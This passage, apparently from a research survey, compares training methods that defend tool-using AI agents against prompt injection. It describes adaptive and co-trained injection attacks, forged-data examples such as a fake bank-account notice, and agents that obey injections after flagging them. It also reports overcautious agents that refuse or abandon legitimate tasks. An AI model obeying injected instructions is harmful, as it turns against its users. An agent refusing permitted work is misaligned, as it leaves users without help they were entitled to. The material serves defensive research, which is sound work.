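To test the novelty reward, He and colleagues trained a new defender on each 50-step batch of attacks and evaluated it against a held-out family of attacks. With the novelty reward, attack success fell from 50% for the first batch to 20% for the last. Without it, attack success rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs finished only five percentage points apart, so the large fall mainly reflects the high starting rate in the run with the novelty reward.

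### Rewards for the defender

The defender first learns from 2,000 written examples. To make them, He and colleagues collected rollouts in which the undefended model had completed both tasks, then had the same model rewrite each one so that it did only the user's. The rewritten examples include reasoning before each tool call. Reinforcement learning follows for 250 steps, with three rewards for each rollout:

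- 1 if the agent did not complete the attacker's task, with a weight of 1.0
- 1 if it completed the user's task, also with a weight of 1.0
- a score from 0 to 1 for its reasoning, with a weight of 0.5

For the reasoning score, a judge answers two yes-or-no questions at every step. The first is whether the reasoning identifies any content that tries to redirect the agent, and the second is whether the planned tool calls follow from the user's task, independently of any instructions in the tool output. The score is the average of all the answers. He and colleagues chose this check because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change the user's request.

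The reasoning reward has the lowest weight, but it can still determine the direction of an update. Suppose two rollouts stop and two are hijacked and complete both tasks. If safety and utility have equal weights, their normalised rewards cancel. If the judge scores the reasoning 1.0 in the rollouts that stopped and 0.9 in the hijacked ones, GDPO normalises these scores to +1 and −1. After weighting, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, before normalisation across the batch. This makes the agent safer, but it also teaches the agent to stop on tasks that it hasn't yet learned to finish safely.

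No reward covers benign utility. The reinforcement-learning stage samples only attacks that worked on the undefended model, so the agent never practises on clean tool output during this stage. He and colleagues use clean tasks only to select which version of the model to keep. That check can reject a version that has become too cautious, but it can't push training towards normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, include some attack-free rollouts in CoER's training.

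### RETA's results

He and colleagues trained on 560 attack cases from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. They tested on AgentDojo's original Slack, banking, workspace and travel suites, which gave them three test sets:

- 420 cases with fixed attacks, from five families that they had kept out of training
- 40 cases with adaptive attacks, which revise an injection after seeing how the agent responds
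- 97 clean tasks

That set has only 40 cases per model because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. The researchers chose cases where a simple attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and preferred those where that model could also finish the user's task.

The strongest baseline was MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on preference pairs using DPO. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training input contains a user's request, some data, and an unrelated instruction planted at the start or end of the data. The preferred response answers the user, and the rejected one obeys the planted instruction. A separate message type marks the data as untrusted. The table also includes "sandwiching", which puts trusted reminders around each tool output and needs no training.

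| Model | Defence | Attack success, adaptive (%) | Utility, adaptive (%) | Attack success, fixed (%) | Utility, fixed (%) | Benign utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 32.1 | 57.5 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | sandwiching | 16.3 | 65.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MetaSecAlign | 12.5 | 69.2 | 3.52 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | RETA | 2.92 | 55.8 | 2.90 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
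| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 14.2 | 47.1 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sandwiching | 7.08 | 40.4 | 6.57 | 34.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaSecAlign | 5.00 | 47.9 | 2.67 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RETA | 3.75 | 49.2 | 1.76 | 36.3 | 45.4 |

On Qwen3-4B under adaptive attack, neither RETA nor MetaSecAlign dominates the other. Each defence was tested with six attack methods on 40 cases, for a total of 240 rollouts. With RETA, the attacker succeeded in 7 rollouts and the agent completed 134 user tasks, compared with 30 and 166 for MetaSecAlign. A weighted sum of these two metrics favours RETA only if the weight on safety is above about 0.58.

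These utility figures include hijacked rollouts in which the agent also finished the user's task. MetaSecAlign stays ahead without them, although RETA blocked more attacks. Even if all 30 of MetaSecAlign's hijacked rollouts finished the user's task, it completed 136 tasks without being hijacked, while RETA completed at most 134.

On Llama-3.1-8B, RETA beat MetaSecAlign on both adaptive metrics, but by only three rollouts out of 240 on each. It completed one fewer of the 97 clean tasks, so it doesn't dominate MetaSecAlign when benign utility is included. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. RETA was also slightly ahead on both models under fixed attacks.

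On clean tasks, RETA's Qwen model completed 59 of 97, compared with 60 for the undefended model and 63 for MetaSecAlign. Relative to the undefended model, its successes fell from 13 to 9 out of 20 on travel tasks and rose from 19 to 23 out of 40 on workspace tasks. The reasoning also makes the agent slower. Workspace tasks took 11.3 seconds on average instead of 4.4 and used nearly twice as many tokens.

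He and colleagues also tested their agent, without retraining it, on fixed attacks from two other benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time on Agent Security Bench and 0.1% on InjecAgent, compared with 16.2% and 4.2% for MetaSecAlign. They reported only attack success for these tests, so an overly cautious agent would also have done well.

### Which parts of RETA helped

The next table compares three ways of training the Qwen model. The injections in the last column come from one adaptive method, a genetic search that keeps and modifies the most promising ones.

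| Training | Benign utility (%) | Attack success, fixed (%) | Utility, fixed (%) | Attack success, genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks only | 44.3 | 26.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Attacks from the simulated attacker | 55.7 | 4.19 | 51.2 | 17.5 |
| Full RETA | 60.8 | 2.90 | 59.2 | 7.50 |

Training on the simulated attacker's injections made the largest difference, improving every metric. Full RETA then improved them all again, but He and colleagues added the reasoning and the multi-objective training in the same step, so we can't tell from the experiment how much either contributed. Against genetic search, this last step also reduced successful attacks only from 7 out of 40 to 3.

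A pilot experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, although it used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced attack success from 19.6% to 4.19% under fixed attacks and from 40.0% to 27.5% under genetic search. Benign utility rose from 49.5% to 54.6%, still below the undefended model's 61.9%. The paper reports the same results under fixed attacks (4.19% attack success and 51.2% utility) for the model trained with reasoning as in the middle row of the table above, so one pair may be a copying error.

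The researchers also compared GDPO with GRPO and two versions of REINFORCE++, another training algorithm without a full value model. On one held-out family of attacks, GDPO had an attack success rate of 2.4%, while the others ranged from 5.6% to 8.8%. GDPO's utility under attack was 57.0%, within the others' range of 53.8% to 62.0%, so at least one alternative was more useful but less safe. This comparison is still the most direct evidence that normalising each reward separately can help when one of them is for safety.

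### Two ways RETA fails

Among the remaining successful attacks, He and colleagues found rollouts in which the model labeled an instruction untrusted and then followed it. They attribute this to sparse rewards, since the security reward scores a whole rollout and nothing directly checks whether each tool call agrees with the reasoning before it.

The reasoning score only weakly penalizes obeying an injection, because identifying the injection satisfies one of the judge's two checks even if the agent then obeys it. For example, a ten-step rollout with perfect reasoning scores until the last step, where the agent identifies the injection but obeys it, still gets a reasoning score of 0.95. The security reward falls to 0, but it doesn't show which step was responsible.

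The other failure is over-defensive reasoning, in which the model treats everything from a tool as unusable, including details that the user's task needs. It blocks the attack but doesn't complete the task. Even on tasks without an attack, it sometimes rejects harmless tool output, leaves out required values or stops early. The researchers suggest rewarding progress at each decision, which would need more detailed checks than current benchmarks have.

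RETA's training may encourage this caution. An agent paying a bill has to take the payee's account number from the file, but the judge checks, among other things, whether the planned calls follow from the user's task "alone". A judge that takes this literally would mark down a correct payment. Because every rollout in the reinforcement-learning stage contains an attack, the agent may also learn to expect one.

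### Preference training with a safer reference

Chen and colleagues think MetaSecAlign fails under strong attack partly because of the reference model in DPO. DPO discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the reference, which here is the undefended model reading the same injected input. That model usually obeys the injection, so training preserves some of the behaviour it should remove.

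Their method, secure preference optimisation (SecPO), compares the trained model with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean version of the input. Researchers have this clean version because they plant the training injections themselves. Let d be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, as the model in training scores them on an injected input. Both methods then minimise

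$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1 in their experiments. The term d_ref is the undefended model's value of the same difference, and it is the only thing that changes. DPO measures it on the injected input and SecPO measures it on the clean one.

Suppose d_ref is −50 on the injected input and +150 on the clean one. If training has raised d to −30, the model still strongly prefers to obey the injection. But DPO's gradient on this example has already dropped to about 12% of its maximum, because −30 is a large improvement on −50. SecPO's gradient is still close to 100% of its maximum, and falls to 12% only when d reaches 170. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the examples where an injection most changes the undefended model's preference.

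Chen and colleagues also train on stronger attacks. For each of 19,157 examples, an attacker model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and the software keeps the best of the 240. They ran this search while training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and reused the saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. The examples come from ordinary instruction-following data and contain no tool-using rollouts.

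This ablation separates the effects of the two changes, unlike RETA's. On an instruction-following benchmark, a genetic search attack succeeded in 93.7% of cases against the Qwen model trained with MetaSecAlign's recipe. Adding the stronger attacks to DPO training lowered this to 60.9%, and replacing DPO with SecPO lowered it to 13.3%.

The next table gives results on agent tasks. In the adaptive test, an attacker model had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. DTaP-Bench has 1,838 attack cases in areas such as finance, medicine and customer service. Chen and colleagues also tested two commercial models, though they ran GPT-5.5 on DTaP-Bench with different agent software.

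| Model | Benign utility, AgentDojo (%) | Benign utility, AgentDyn (%) | Adaptive attack success, AgentDojo (%) | Attack success, DTaP-Bench (%) | Utility under attack, DTaP-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 89.7 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, MetaSecAlign | 87.6 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 45.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 90.7 | 71.7 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8 | 83.3 | 11.3 | 20.8 | 71.2 |
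| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8 | 70.0 | – | 2.2 | 58.2 |

SecPO's model far outperforms the undefended one on DTaP-Bench, and its benign utility was the same or slightly higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence does not noticeably reduce utility, but the agent tests are too small to rule out a modest loss. AgentDyn has only 60 clean tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for SecPO's score runs from 59% to 83%. A version of SecPO trained on simple fixed attacks completed 47 of those tasks, compared with 43 for the version trained on strong ones. Training on stronger attacks may make the agent more cautious, or the difference could be noise.

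In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task. If the 74.5% utility figure includes those cases, the agent completed the task safely in about 70% of cases. Many of the successful injections presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, so the agent could obey the attacker and still complete the task.

RETA's attack success rate of 7.5% and SecPO's 8.8% can't be used to rank the two methods, because they come from tests of very different difficulty. Under genetic search, MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate of 25.0% in He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B and 78.8% in Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B. He and colleagues' search had 200 attempts and a four-billion-parameter attacker, while Chen and colleagues' had 800 attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker.

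SecPO shows that a model can resist strong attacks without reasoning before each action, since the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning in training and testing. They have not yet extended SecPO to reasoning models.

### Training attackers and defenders together

RETA's attacker trains against a frozen, undefended model, so it never has to get past the defender. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues train both sides at once. The attacker can inject text several times in one rollout and revise later attempts based on the agent's responses. It receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed attack that is properly formatted. PPO trains each side with its own value model, and each side also trains against earlier versions of the other so that the defender doesn't forget how to handle old attacks.

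After reinforcement learning, CoER adds a supervised stage. The trained attackers challenge two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Programs check which rollouts finished the user's task safely, and the defender learns to imitate 5,760 of those that did.

The table shows results on 1,187 adaptive cases for agents trained from Qwen3.5-9B. Safe completion means the agent finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's. The figures are averages over three evaluation runs of each trained model.

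| Training | Benign utility (%) | Attack success (%) | Safe completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| PPO against fixed attacks | 75.6 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO against fixed attacks | 78.8 | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| Attacker and defender together | 80.0 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| The same, with earlier opponents | 79.2 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| Full CoER | 80.5 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Co-training made the agent safer and more useful than PPO against fixed attacks did, but about a quarter of attacks still succeeded after reinforcement learning. Training the agent to imitate successful rollouts stopped almost all attacks and raised safe completion by 21 points. A reward can only reinforce behaviour that the agent already tries. If the agent never finishes a task safely under a particular attack, reinforcement learning can only favour some failures over others, whereas an example shows the agent what to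 do. Zhang and colleagues found that starting from the co-trained model also helped when the teachers, amount of data and number of updates were the same, so imitation doesn't explain the whole result.

GRPO did worse than no training on safe completion. The researchers kept the GRPO checkpoint from step 50, when its training reward peaked, and the co-trained model's checkpoint from step 430. The result may therefore reflect a short or unstable run more than a general weakness of GRPO.

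The attacker in this test had fixed weights and adapted its injections only within a rollout. It did not search through hundreds of attempts against each defender, so the 0.2% is not comparable with SecPO's 8.8%. CoER's training environment and main evaluation both cover seven domains, whereas RETA was tested on suites it had not trained on.

An earlier co-training method, ARLAS, trains a web agent against both its current attacker and older ones. According to Chen and colleagues, its reported security gain on AgentDojo was only about 1%, even against simple fixed attacks. This suggests that training the agent and attacker together is not enough by itself.

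### What laboratories report

OpenAI uses co-training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker can change one tool response or a limited set of files, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting its final attack. Invalid attacks earn no reward. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, as in RETA and CoER. The paper does not give the reward weights.

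Wallace and colleagues say this training used computing power on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI has used the attacker or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. The researchers report that GPT-5.6 was the company's most robust model when they wrote, but that robustness "remains far from solved". Their attacker found working injections against every earlier GPT-5 model.

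Outside tests give some support to the claim of progress. In figures that Chen and colleagues collected, the adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 86% of AgentDojo cases and against GPT-5.5 in 11.3%, while benign utility rose from 87.6% to 93.8%. GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, GPT-5.5 ran with medium reasoning, and the models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to adversarial training alone.

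Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on DTaP-Bench in the earlier table, at 2.2%, but also the lowest utility under attack. It completed 42 of the 60 clean AgentDyn tasks, against 50 for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues inspected its rollouts and found that excessive refusals accounted for much of the shortfall, so a model's resistance to attacks can come at the expense of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

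### Is the trade-off inherent?

SecPO starts from an ideal model that responds to an injected input exactly as the undefended model would respond to the same input without the injection. Such a model would resist every attack and lose no utility. If this definition fits the task, security and utility don't conflict in principle, and any loss of utility comes from flaws in training. The results for SecPO and GPT-5.5 suggest that better training can remove much of that loss.

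The definition assumes that the agent knows which inputs are untrusted, and that removing the attacker's text would take away nothing that the user needs. Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals for a defence, which ask progressively more of the agent:

- ignore injected content while doing the user's task
- process text that looks like instructions as data, without obeying it
- follow an instruction in untrusted data only if it is consistent with what the user asked for

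Their training aims at the first goal, and they regard the third as an open problem. For example, an agent that sorts a user's inbox may have to act on requests in the emails, but the user hasn't necessarily authorised every action that is relevant to the task.

Rewards face a harder limit when genuine and malicious data look the same. Suppose a file contains a notice that a supplier has moved to a new bank account. If a forged notice is indistinguishable from a genuine one, the agent has to follow both with the same probability a. Its success rate on genuine notices and the attacker's success rate on forged ones then both equal a, so no choice of reward can raise one without raising the other.

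The agent can overcome this limit only by getting more information, such as by asking the user or checking a trusted record of the supplier's details. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to rely more on misleading information of this kind, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install a malicious package without telling it to. A defender trained only to spot instructions would have nothing to detect. To learn when to check, the agent would need training tasks that allow checking and a utility reward that doesn't count a justified question to the user as a failure.

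## Rewards for individual tool calls and rubric scores

A single score for a finished rollout doesn't show which step caused it. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to pay a supplier. At step 4 it checks the account number against the company's records, and at step 8 it obeys a planted instruction and emails those records to a stranger. A judge marks the rollout unsafe. GRPO then gives every token the model wrote the same negative advantage, so the update discourages the check as strongly as the leak. Likewise, if an agent takes nine useful steps and then refuses to continue for no good reason, all nine lose probability along with the refusal.

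Comparing many rollouts partly corrects this. A step that appears equally often in good and bad rollouts gets advantages that roughly cancel, while the leak appears only in bad ones and keeps a negative advantage. But the correction is slow, and it fails when steps tend to occur together. If the agent checks the records mainly in rollouts long enough to reach the planted instruction, the check will look harmful.

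Developers can score intermediate steps, as SafeSearch does with queries and RETA does with reasoning. They can also score a rollout on more than safety and success. More detailed scoring doesn't solve the credit assignment problem by itself, because GRPO still gives every step the same credit if the scores are added into a single total.

### Acting, refusing or asking the user

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a third option beside acting and refusing. The rewarded behaviour depends on the request and the tool:

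- If the request is benign, the agent should call the tool directly without asking for confirmation, even if the tool is a sensitive one.
- If the request is malicious, the agent should refuse.
- If the request is ambiguous and needs a sensitive tool, the agent should ask the user through a special tag and act only after the user approves.

For ambiguous requests, the reward depends on whether the agent asked and whether it executed the sensitive action. Because benign requests call for direct action, an agent can't earn the full reward by asking about everything. However, the developer has to label the training tasks by request type in advance, and the deployed agent has to identify the type itself.

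*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward adapted from this design, without the confirmation tag. On benign tasks, the agent earned 1 if it called any tool. On sensitive tasks, it earned 1 if it called at least one tool and used only tools on a safe list. On harmful tasks, it earned 1 if it refused and called no tool. A rollout that ran out of space earned 0.

This reward roughly halved the average risk score of two Qwen3 models but lowered their tool-calling accuracy by three to four points. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training collapsed in all three attempts and accuracy fell to zero. The reward is very coarse, giving full marks to any tool call on a benign task, even a useless one. If a harmful task looks innocent until the agent reads a file, an agent that reads it and then refuses gets 0, the same as one that carries out the task.

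*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects more generally to scoring agents on whether they refuse or comply. A refusal can leave the user stranded, and this kind of score can't detect an agent that uses more authority than a task requires. If a user asks an agent to share one file and it shares the whole folder, it gets full marks for complying with a benign request. The paper cites evidence that when models err, they tend to take too much authority, and abstain in under 1.5% of cases.

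### An explicit check before acting

MOSAIC, a method by Agarwal and colleagues, makes the agent's choice of what to do next a visible part of its output. The agent first writes a plan. It decides at each step whether to write a separate safety check, which covers matters such as irreversible effects, changes to permissions and risks in the latest tool output. After a check, it calls a tool, changes its plan, asks for clarification or uses the refusal tool.

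A language model compares the rollouts in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. With four rollouts per prompt, each rollout earns a point for every other rollout it beats and half a point for a tie, for a maximum of 3. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and turns longer than 400 tokens lose points.

Comparing pairs lets the timing of a mistake affect the reward. Suppose one rollout refuses a harmful request at once, another refuses after opening a sensitive file, and two carry out the request. A yes-or-no score for the ending gives both refusals an advantage of +1. If the judge ranks the rollouts in that order, with the last two tied, their points are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and their advantages are +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The late refusal still has a positive advantage, which also applies to the tokens that opened the file.

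Agarwal and colleagues trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows percentages before and after training. The first two columns of results come from AgentHarm, and the last two from Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Successful injections through tools | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 to 87 | 13 to 15 | 40 to 33 | 90 to 84 |
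| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 to 89 | 13 to 23 | 46 to 43 | 44 to 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 to 88 | 43 to 19 | 28 to 39 | 78 to 91 |

The researchers describe these as gains adapted to each model's weakness, but Phi-4 became easier to attack as well as more useful. The safety check probably contributed little to Qwen3's large gain in completed tasks, because Qwen3 wrote the check on only 0.1% of its turns. Before training, it used over 1,000 tokens per turn. The length penalty subtracts 3 points from a 1,600-token turn, which is as much as a rollout can earn from the judge. After training, Qwen3 used about 260 tokens per turn and rarely got stuck in long reasoning.

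The check mattered more for Qwen2.5, which wrote one on 72% of its turns. Without it, the trained model refused 59% of harmful tasks. With the check, but with each rollout scored individually instead of compared in pairs, it refused 79%. Both simpler versions completed more benign tasks on Agent Security Bench than the full method (94% and 89%, against 84%), so part of the full method's extra safety came with lower utility.

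### Separate scores for tools, arguments, response and helpfulness

Loye and colleagues' own method, RUBAS, uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria on four dimensions:

- tool use, such as whether the agent avoided a forbidden tool or called tools in the right order
- arguments, such as whether an amount stays within a limit and no password appears
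- the safety of the final response
- helpfulness, such as whether the agent completed the steps the user needed

A small judge model decides whether the agent refused, and programs check every other criterion. If the rubric limits sharing to one file, checking a call's arguments can catch an agent that shares the whole folder. The score on each dimension runs from −1, if the rollout meets none of the criteria, to 1, if it meets all of them. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, with different weights for each type of task.

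| Task type | Training tasks | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 235 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 118 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

On a harmful task, an agent that refuses at once can score 1. An agent that calls a forbidden tool and then refuses can score (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5)/6, which is 0. One that fails every criterion scores −1. The rubric therefore separates an early refusal from a late one without a judge comparing them. But the total covers the whole rollout, so the agent gets no direct signal about which call was wrong. The weights for harmful tasks also don't reward helpfulness, so they don't favour a constructive refusal over a bare one.

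The next table gives results for the rule-based reward and for RUBAS. Average risk combines four benchmarks of harmful requests, unsafe tool use and injections. Accuracy refers to tool calls on BFCL.

| Model | Training | Average risk (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | rule-based reward | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 54.8 | 85.3 |
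| Qwen3-14B | rule-based reward | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | none | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | rule-based reward | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

RUBAS made the smaller Qwen model clearly safer than the simpler rule-based reward did, but the larger one only slightly safer. The most distinctive benefit of RUBAS may be stability, since the rule-based reward destroyed the GLM model's ability to call tools. RUBAS also made the agents better at avoiding invented tool results. On one test of this, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 33.6 to 61.6 with RUBAS and to 53.5 with the rule-based reward.

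Loye and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time on Qwen3-8B. Without the response score, the safety score (100 minus the average risk) fell by 12.0 points, and without the tool score it fell by 5.7. Removing the helpfulness score lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the argument score made the agent 6.2 points safer but 3.8 points less accurate. They see this as a trade-off, in which checking arguments makes the agent more reliable at its tasks but somewhat lowers its measured safety.

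Only 5% of the training tasks were benign. The BFCL tests that Loye and colleagues used compare tool calls with reference answers but don't measure whether agents complete long tasks. As with AgentAlign, a modest drop on these tests could understate the loss in multi-step work. RUBAS did teach useful caution in one of their examples, where a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". The RUBAS agent asked for confirmation, while most of the other trained models deleted files.

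### A safety judge and task rules in simulated environments

Measuring task success at every rollout is expensive if each one needs a working copy of a bank or an office system. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replaces these with small Python programs that simulate 323 tools. Each program calculates a utility score U by rule. A separate language model, trained to find unsafe behaviour anywhere in a rollout, gives a safety score S. The reward depends on the task:

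$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{clean task} \\ S & \text{malicious request} \\ 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U & \text{task with an injection} \end{cases}$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, the agent earns 1 for a safe success on an injected task, 0.5 for a success that also obeys the attacker, and 0.25 for stopping safely. Continuing therefore always has a higher expected reward than stopping, however likely a hijack is, as long as the agent finishes the user's task. This strongly protects utility, but the agent loses less reward by giving up safety than by giving up utility.

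The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, and with both in sequence. The fine-tuning examples mixed ordinary tool use with safe behaviour. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | Harm score, AgentHarm | Attack success, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDyn | Tool-call accuracy, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
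| None | 57.5 | 10.5 | 77.2 | 49.4 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary tool use only | 45.6 | 4.8 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with safety examples | 20.3 | 0.7 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.5 | 4.6 | 80.5 | 19.4 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 81.3 |

The paper concludes that combining both stages improves safety "while guaranteeing general task utility". Its BFCL score supports that, but benign utility fell by 24 points on AgentDojo and by 27 on AgentDyn. Fine-tuning on ordinary tool use alone had already halved benign utility on both benchmarks, so safety examples can't explain all of the loss.

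Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning recovered some utility but lost some safety. The attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 2.8% on AgentDojo and from 23.8% to 46.8% on Agent Security Bench, as one would expect from a reward that ranks completing the task while hijacked above stopping safely. The judge also adds noise, since its four-billion-parameter version was 92.2% accurate on one test of unsafe rollouts and 72.4% on a harder one.

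### Repairing the agent's own failures

CoER took its examples of safe success from stronger models. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, instead have the agent create its own by rewriting its failures. Their method, FATE, works in rounds:

1. The model attempts tasks, and the benchmarks' own checks score each rollout on security, utility, avoidance of over-refusal and valid use of tools.
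2. For each failure, the same model reads the task, its failed rollout and the scores, then proposes several repairs.
3. The software resets the environment, runs each repair and scores it again.
4. It discards repairs that fall below minimum scores for utility, over-refusal or valid tool use, and then any that another remaining repair dominates.
5. If several remain, a formula favours those with a high weighted average and no serious weakness.
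6. The model learns to reproduce the selected repairs, then trains by reinforcement learning on new ones.

The minimum scores matter because refusing is often the easiest way to repair an unsafe rollout. A bare refusal of a legitimate task has perfect security, so no hijacked repair could dominate it, and a Pareto comparison alone might keep it. Step 4 removes it because its utility is too low.

However, security has no minimum score. If every repair for an attacked task either refuses or finishes the task while obeying the attacker, the thresholds remove the refusals and a hijacked repair becomes the training example. A minimum for security would leave that failure with no example, which seems preferable. The reinforcement-learning stage also uses the formula from step 5 as its reward, which again combines the four scores into one number, so a large gain on one can offset a loss on another.

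Yin and colleagues tested FATE after two rounds, and the agent improved on the untrained model by every measure they reported. On AgentDojo, attack success for Qwen3-8B fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and task success under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2%. On AgentHarm, compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. The agent also refused slightly fewer benign tasks.

The headline figures for these gains match the paper's comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B, although its abstract presents them as improvements over "strong baselines". Task success rose by nearly the same amount for models from five developers, between 25.8 and 26.2 points, which is a surprisingly narrow range for separate training runs. In a test on the Qwen3 family, larger models improved more, with attack success falling by 17 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by 30 points at 32 billion.

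### When the actions are clicks

A call to a payment tool includes the payee and the amount, so a program can check both before any money moves. A computer-use agent instead works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. A click at a given position might close a window or approve a transfer, depending on what is on the screen, so a rubric for tool arguments has no payee or amount to check.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, deal with this by planting known hazards. They take a task with a program that scores its result and add a fake dialog, misleading text, an imitation website, stray login details or a malicious note. Another program looks for the forbidden event after every step. For instance, it checks whether a click landed inside the fake dialog. Each rollout then gets the score

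$$r = r_c \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{no hazard triggered at step } t]$$

where r_c is the task score and the product is 1 only if every step was safe. An agent that triggers a hazard and later undoes the damage still scores 0, whereas a check of the final screen might miss the mistake.

Kang and colleagues used the hazard tasks to select demonstrations, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 2,199 successes on ordinary tasks, 460 rollouts that avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the completion of ordinary tasks. They divided each rollout's advantage by its number of steps, since otherwise a 40-step rollout would influence the update ten times as much as a 4-step one. This evens out the influence of long and short rollouts but doesn't identify which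 steps deserve credit.

| Training | Tasks completed, OSWorld (%) | Attacks avoided, OS-BLIND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning without refusals | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuning with refusals in place of hazard avoidance | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning on all three types | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three types, then reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

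The 81 refusals account for most of the improvement in safety. That is a little worrying, because OS-BLIND pairs benign instructions with risky surroundings and counts an attack as avoided if the agent refuses or fails. The agent may therefore have learned partly to abandon honest users. The demonstrations of avoiding a hazard and continuing helped to preserve utility, since replacing them with more refusals lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points. Rewarding only task completion afterwards reduced attack avoidance by just two points, a much smaller drop than the search agents showed in tests that made them search before refusing.

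### Credit for each turn

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, come closest to giving credit at the right step. Their agent practises conversations with a simulated dementia patient and calls no tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about tool-calling agents. After every turn, fixed rules convert the patient's behaviour into distress and resistance levels, each from 0 to 3. The agent's reward for a turn is how far each level fell. If distress falls from 3 to 1 after a reply, that reply earns 2.

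The method, T²-GRPO, ranks these two rewards against those of other rollouts at the same turn, and ranks a judge's three scores for the whole conversation across the group. It rescales each rank to run from −1 to 1 and adds all five. If a separate judge finds a serious safety violation, every turn in that conversation gets a fixed advantage of −λ instead of this sum.

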